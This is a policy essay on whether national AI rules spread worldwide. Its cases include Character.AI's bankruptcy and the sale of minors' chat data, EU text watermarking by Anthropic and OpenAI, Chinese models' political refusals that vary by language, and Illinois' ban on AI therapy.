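Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The operational problems alone would probably have bankrupted it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month.

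Character.AI's bankruptcy showed how fragile its protections for children were. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the court that they had tried and failed to agree on safety terms with the company. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes their warning that the ban on open-ended chat for minors "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time", including by a buyer. The ban also didn't cover the Stories feature.

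The states wanted any buyer to check users' ages with more than a stated birth date, keep restricting minors' chats and remove characters that posed as doctors or therapists. They also wanted users to be able to delete their data before a sale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a standard contract the company filed in November for buyers of the platform contained none of the states' nine conditions.

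The dispute then centred on Character.AI's plan to sell the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). In *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, Constantin (2026) reports the states' complaint that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Oregon had already obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

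The states seem to have gained a concession. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and that the sale would exclude under-18s' accounts and data (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). However, the company relied for years on the ages users stated, so the buyer may still receive the conversations of children who claimed to be adults. The buyer said it was committed to high safety standards, which is a much weaker assurance than a court order.

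A hearing on the sale was due on 7 and 8 December. Character.AI has one platform, so if the Delaware bankruptcy judge attached the states' safety conditions to the sale, those conditions could apply to teenagers worldwide, including in countries whose own regulators had never dealt with the company.

### China and Brazil

Authorities in China and Brazil have also acted against specific AI products. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion app, over sexual content that it considered harmful to minors, and ordered the company to fix the problem. In August 2025 Brazil's federal attorney general's office gave Meta 72 hours to remove chatbots that posed as children and talked about sex. Users had built these chatbots with Meta's tools.

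Both authorities acted before their countries' newer child-safety rules took effect. Deleting a character normally removes it for users in every country, so a demand like Brazil's can have a worldwide effect. But removing one character changes very little about how the company's other chatbots treat children.

### How the routes compare

The table measures speed from the first formal step to the first known change in the product.

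| Route and case | First change | Known cost to the company | Where the change applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy order: Replika | Days | Suspension in Italy; €5 million fine two years later | Service suspended in Italy; erotic role-play removed worldwide |
| Privacy order: ChatGPT | About four weeks | Four weeks' Italian business; €15 million fine annulled | Italy, the EU or worldwide, depending on the change |
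| EU platform law: Grok | None since the case opened that is clearly due to it | No fine yet | None |
| FTC study: six companies | None clearly due to it | Cost of answering | None |
| State lawsuit: Kentucky against Character.AI | None clearly due to it | Legal costs | None |
| Family lawsuit: Garcia against Character.AI | Same day | Undisclosed settlement after about 15 months | Apparently worldwide |
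| Family lawsuit: Raine against OpenAI | Nearly five weeks | Case continuing | Worldwide |

The fastest changes followed Italy's orders and the families' lawsuits. Although these have little in common legally, both threatened the company with a large loss almost immediately. Blocking a service stops its business the same day, and a lawsuit over a child's death brings bad press long before a court rules. Slower forms of enforcement mostly gave companies time to negotiate.

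The table probably overstates the effect of the family lawsuits, because it includes only well-known cases. OpenAI may also have been working on parental controls before the Raines sued.

### American settlements and foreign fines

Foreign fines have changed chatbots very little. The €15 million fine on OpenAI came 19 months after ChatGPT had returned to Italy, and a court annulled it before it had any effect. The Garante fined Luka for age checks that were still deficient two years after the regulator first acted. Because a fine is a known sum, a company can also weigh it against the revenue it earns in one country.

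American liability has no such limit. If OpenAI settled all 33 coordinated cases for an average of $10 million (an invented figure), it would pay $330 million, about 20 times the Italian fine, and other families could still sue. American courts can also collect from American companies, whereas Ofcom has collected less than 2% of its fines.

However, these arguments are about lawsuits, and there is much less evidence about settlements. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors more than a month before it settled with the families. No published settlement is known to require a chatbot company to change its product. A settlement can even reduce the pressure for change, because it ends the case before a jury can find the product defective and before other companies can learn from it what the law requires.

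A settlement with state attorneys general might be different, because they can insist on published terms and go back to court if a company breaks them. But they represent their own residents, so if OpenAI promised eight states that it would check ages with documents, it would have little reason to do so in France. If it promised to change how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager, it would probably apply the change more widely, for the same reasons it would if a law required the change.

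Replika's removal of erotic role-play suggests that a foreign regulator can also have a worldwide effect. The removal came after a block and before any fine, so regulators who want to change a global product quickly should probably rely less on fines and more on credible threats to suspend the service. But a block also cuts off adults and children who use the chatbot safely, as it did for ChatGPT's Italian users in April 2023.

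Neither route works well against a company that is running out of money. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits, and families must then compete with other creditors for whatever is left. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August 2026, so the winning bid of about $32 million would have covered roughly four months of losses. Such a company can't pay much in damages and may need teenage users too badly to turn them away.

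## Other rules on AI behaviour

Child safety is an unusual subject for a law, so companies may respond differently to other rules on AI. Four such rules are useful for comparison: the EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content, its duties for general-purpose models, China's limits on political content, and an Illinois law against AI therapy.

| | Marks on AI text (EU) | Testing and documentation (EU) | Political content (China) | AI therapy (Illinois) |
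| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can companies divide it by place? | Yes for consumer apps, less easily for business customers | Hardly | Partly, through language | Roughly, by state |
| Can they divide it by user? | Yes, if customers opt in | No | Not reliably | Not within a general-purpose chatbot |
| Cost of the strict version elsewhere | Low, though some users object | Low for tests, higher for disclosure | Very high | High |
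| Agreement that the harm is real | Moderate | Broad for catastrophes, weaker for secrecy about training data | Very little | Disputed |
| Response so far | Anthropic worldwide, OpenAI in the EU | More paperwork, little visible change in products | Different answers in different languages | Small apps left or changed their labels |

### Invisible marks in AI text

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* (Loupia, 2026). Under a voluntary code on how to comply, companies should put signed metadata in files that can carry it and an invisible watermark in everything except text under 200 tokens (about 150 words), according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Commission lists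 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

A text watermark depends on the model's choice of words. After "The weather today was cold and", for instance, "overcast" and "grey" may fit about equally well, and normally a random number decides between them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarked model derives this number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Anyone with the key can later check whether a passage matches the choices the key would have produced.

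Anthropic and OpenAI signed the same code but chose differently where to mark AI-generated text. Anthropic decided to mark Claude's text worldwide because it had no "durable way to scope it by region", and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still described the marking as worldwide in December. In October, OpenAI announced that it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the EU. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on in any country, but that it is off by default.

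Anthropic's decision is probably the clearest example of the Brussels effect in AI. The company named EU law as its reason, whereas companies rarely mention a law in their child-safety announcements. The United Nations University points out that the Act doesn't require marks on a reply to a user in Singapore or São Paulo. California's transparency rules took effect in the same week, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, so the EU may not have been the only influence. But California's rules don't explain marks in Singapore any better than the Act does.

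OpenAI's choice shows that a company can apply the rule to EU users alone, at least for some products. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka noted that a company adds the watermark while the model writes, without retraining it, and asked why Anthropic couldn't do this only for EU users. Someone replied that a provider can't know where the text will end up. If EU law covers text that an American generates and posts on a German website, the only safe option is to mark text worldwide. OpenAI evidently disagrees with that reasoning or accepts the risk.

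The two companies may also differ in how they treat business customers. OpenAI can usually tell which country a ChatGPT user is in, but when an American firm builds its own service on a model, the model's developer may not know where that firm's customers are. OpenAI lets the firm decide whether to mark the text, while Anthropic does the marking itself, even when customers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Divisibility therefore depends partly on how much responsibility a company is willing to pass on to its business customers.

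The strict version costs little to run, because a watermark produces no extra text. Google DeepMind, which developed the method that Anthropic adapted, found no significant difference in users' ratings when it watermarked some of Gemini's replies. *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), on the technology blog Daring Fireball, nevertheless calls it unacceptable to sacrifice any clarity for hidden clues. Two academics who led the drafting of the code replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the code exempts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). OpenAI made its decision about two months after this dispute, and may also have considered students, who would presumably prefer a chatbot whose text carries no watermark.

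OpenAI's local version protects Europeans only partly, because they also read text generated elsewhere. Its detector also misses some marked text. According to Rijo, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology, but changing a quarter of the words cut that rate to 17%. Both companies limit their text detectors to approved organisations. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, is "disappointed" that the public has no effective tool (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

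The law probably mattered less for images. In 2024, OpenAI joined the steering committee of C2PA, a common standard for recording where a file came from. It added an invisible watermark to its images in May 2026, three months before the EU duty began. InfoQ (2026) describes OpenAI and Meta as using the same standard, so companies already had a common method when the law took effect.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

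Under the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

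These duties are hard to confine to one country. A company that has tested whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon has no reason to repeat the test for each country, and people anywhere can read a published summary. The theory therefore predicts a strong Brussels effect. So far, however, the rules seem to have had little effect inside or outside Europe.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) had found no training summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI by 20 January 2026. The four it did find came from less prominent developers, such as the Swiss National AI Initiative. OpenAI now publishes summaries, so the duty to publish them may have begun to work as enforcement approached.

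A separate code of practice helps companies meet these duties. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 39 models, 18 of them from organisations that had signed the code. The signatories were more open overall, but almost all of the difference was in how well they explained what customers could do with their models, which a commercial provider has to explain anyway. They were no more open about training data or computing costs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) judged that EU policy had had little effect on openness, though it noted that penalties were not yet available.

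Smaller developers often do the minimum too. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that most references to the AI Act were brief statements that claimed compliance, classified the risk or passed responsibility to users. Few explained how the developer had complied.

Companies may disclose so little because they can't limit a disclosure to one region. A company that describes its training data to Europeans also describes it to competitors in China and to American lawyers looking for copyright violations. This gives it a reason to reveal no more than EU law requires, so a disclosure rule can affect many countries without achieving much in any of them.

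Companies also accept some rules and reject others. Meta refused to sign the EU's general-purpose AI code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety chapter, according to Euronews (2025). A year later, Meta signed the code on marking content. It apparently objected more to the first code's burdens than to EU codes in general.

The testing duties could eventually change products more than the disclosure duties. Some companies' safety policies contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let them consider releasing a riskier model if competitors have already released unsafe ones. Uuk reports that the AI Office told signatories in July that they could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. If the office enforces that limit, a company might make its model safer for everyone, or it might release the model in the United States and keep it out of Europe.

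### China's limits on political content

China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity. Many democracies protect some of the speech these rules forbid. An American company that applied the rules worldwide would lose customers and risk a scandal, so the theory predicts that they will stay local. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic avoid the problem by staying out of mainland China.

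Chinese companies also offer their models to foreigners. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered politically sensitive questions factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese. GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, answered all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, but in Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong.

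Some of the Chinese models refused even the plain question "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" Microsoft's Phi-4 instead refused more often as the wording became more extreme, which looks more like the result of ordinary safety training. The different treatment of Chinese politics was concentrated in Chinese companies' models, although a small first screen had suggested that models from other countries showed it too. The results give little reason to think that China's rules have changed American chatbots.

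Counting only refusals understates the difference between languages. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected the question or gave only limited help in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. This may explain why *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused almost equally often in English (2.5%) and Chinese (2.7%). That study also found that the models refused material about the persecution of Chinese intellectuals in both languages, so some of the restrictions affect English speakers.

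A user's language is also an unreliable guide to their location. A Chinese speaker in Toronto may get the restricted answers, and an English speaker in Shanghai may get freer ones. Child-safety protections could also vary by language if companies test their safeguards mainly in English. A chatbot might then protect a Spanish-speaking teenager in California less well than an English-speaking one in Kenya, where the law doesn't require that protection.

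### The Illinois law against AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, while letting licensed professionals use it for administrative and supplementary work. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the regulator that enforces the law, lists protecting patients and protecting the jobs of the state's therapists as aims of the law.

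Ash, an app marketed as an AI designed for therapy, stopped people in Illinois from setting up a profile, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). Newsday reported that another app, Earkick, stayed but changed its description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". A company can easily make this change for all its users, but it doesn't protect them if they get the same advice.

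General-purpose chatbots don't appear to have changed in response to Illinois' ban on AI therapy. Fortune (2025) reported that Ash, in a message to blocked users, complained that the law had banned apps like Ash but left alone the chatbots it was meant to regulate. Ash has an interest in saying so, but Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* also argues that people will keep asking other chatbots for help. It isn't clear when a conversation about a divorce becomes therapy. A policy expert quoted in the Daily Herald asked whether a company could comply just by adding a disclaimer.

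Both houses of the Illinois legislature passed the law unanimously, according to GovTech's *Which state has become the first to ban AI therapists?*, but that doesn't establish wide agreement about the harm. Legislators can agree that a chatbot shouldn't pose as a licensed therapist and still disagree about whether a lonely adult may ask it for advice. The conservative think tank AEI objects that the law is partly meant to protect existing jobs. Many users may also have no therapist to see instead, because the country doesn't have enough of them.

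### Where child safety is a poor guide

Child safety has unusually broad support. Governments as different as China's and Australia's have acted against children's emotional dependence on chatbots, and few people defend a company whose chatbot flirts with a 14-year-old. Applying the same restrictions to adults would limit their choices, so a company has more to lose by extending adult restrictions to countries that don't require them.

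Lawsuits probably prompted most of the worldwide child-safety changes, but they have no close equivalent in three of the four comparison cases. It is hard to show that an unmarked AI-written essay, a missing training summary or an evasive answer about Tiananmen caused a measurable injury, so companies facing such rules can concentrate on what the regulator will do. Mental health advice is the exception, because families can also sue over the death of an adult.

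App stores have less influence in the other cases too. Apple could act against Talkie's sexual content, but it can't tell from an app whether a company has described its training data properly, and it has little commercial reason to find out.

Age is also an unusually convenient way to divide users, because minors are easy to define as a group and bring in little money. Few other rules single out a group like this. A rule on AI therapy, for example, might restrict people in a mental-health crisis, but they don't form a fixed group, and a company would have to infer something much more private than age to identify them.

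These differences mostly make other rules less likely to spread than child-safety rules. Watermarking rules are an exception. They got much less public support, but users lose nothing when a reply is watermarked, and a rule that few people notice can spread more easily than a popular one that makes the product worse.

### Whether rules should differ

The case for different rules is that societies differ in their needs as well as their values. A country with long waits for therapists might reasonably allow an AI service that Illinois bans. The arguments for letting American states experiment apply to countries too.

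The argument against local versions is that they give the least protection to people whose governments have weak regulators or little bargaining power. Some harms also cross borders. Europeans can read unmarked text from anywhere, and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon in one country endangers people in others. "Societies differ" is a weak defence of China's political limits, because the people who get the restricted answers can't vote out the government that requires the restrictions.

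A reasonable compromise is to set common minimum rules for harms that cross borders and let jurisdictions differ where the effects fall mainly on their own residents. Mental-health advice is much better suited to local rules than weapons testing is. But even justified local versions carry a risk, because a company that can reliably change its chatbot for one country will find it harder to tell an authoritarian government that political censorship is technically impossible.

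### Conditional predictions

The four cases suggest that companies' responses will depend on what a rule affects, and that a single forecast for all AI regulation would be a mistake. Each of these predictions could be wrong.

| If a rule... | Companies will probably... | Observation that would refute the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| requires a general change to a model's training | apply it worldwide | A large company sells a separately trained model in the regulated market for over a year and the unchanged one elsewhere |
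| restricts particular replies that adults value | restrict them only where they must | Most large chatbots refuse the same replies in places with no such rule, though no lawsuit or scandal has occurred |
| requires public documents | publish one version and reveal little more than necessary | Companies publish detailed accounts of their training data for older models well before August 2027 |
| is cheap and barely noticeable, but hard to limit to one place | start worldwide, then retreat once they can separate users | Anthropic gains a reliable way to limit watermarks to the EU and still marks text everywhere a year later |
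| forbids speech that other countries protect | make a local version or stay out | An American company enters China and applies its political limits to users in the United States |
| covers a purpose, such as therapy, and has vague limits | leave or change their labels if they are specialised, and otherwise change little | ChatGPT refuses emotional-support conversations in Illinois but allows them in Indiana |

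The first two predictions imply that duties on training will spread further than duties on particular outputs. If companies applied both kinds of rule equally often outside the countries that made them, the distinction would not help forecast which rules spread. Evidence from Chinese models calls for some caution, because one model can behave very differently in two languages. A French rule about replies in French might therefore affect a model's training without changing its replies in English.

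The watermark prediction may be the first to be properly tested. Anthropic says it will keep evaluating other approaches, while OpenAI describes its regional rollout as a chance to learn. If the AI Office decided that the Act covers any text that reaches European readers, OpenAI would have a strong reason to watermark text worldwide, and Anthropic would have much less reason to stop.
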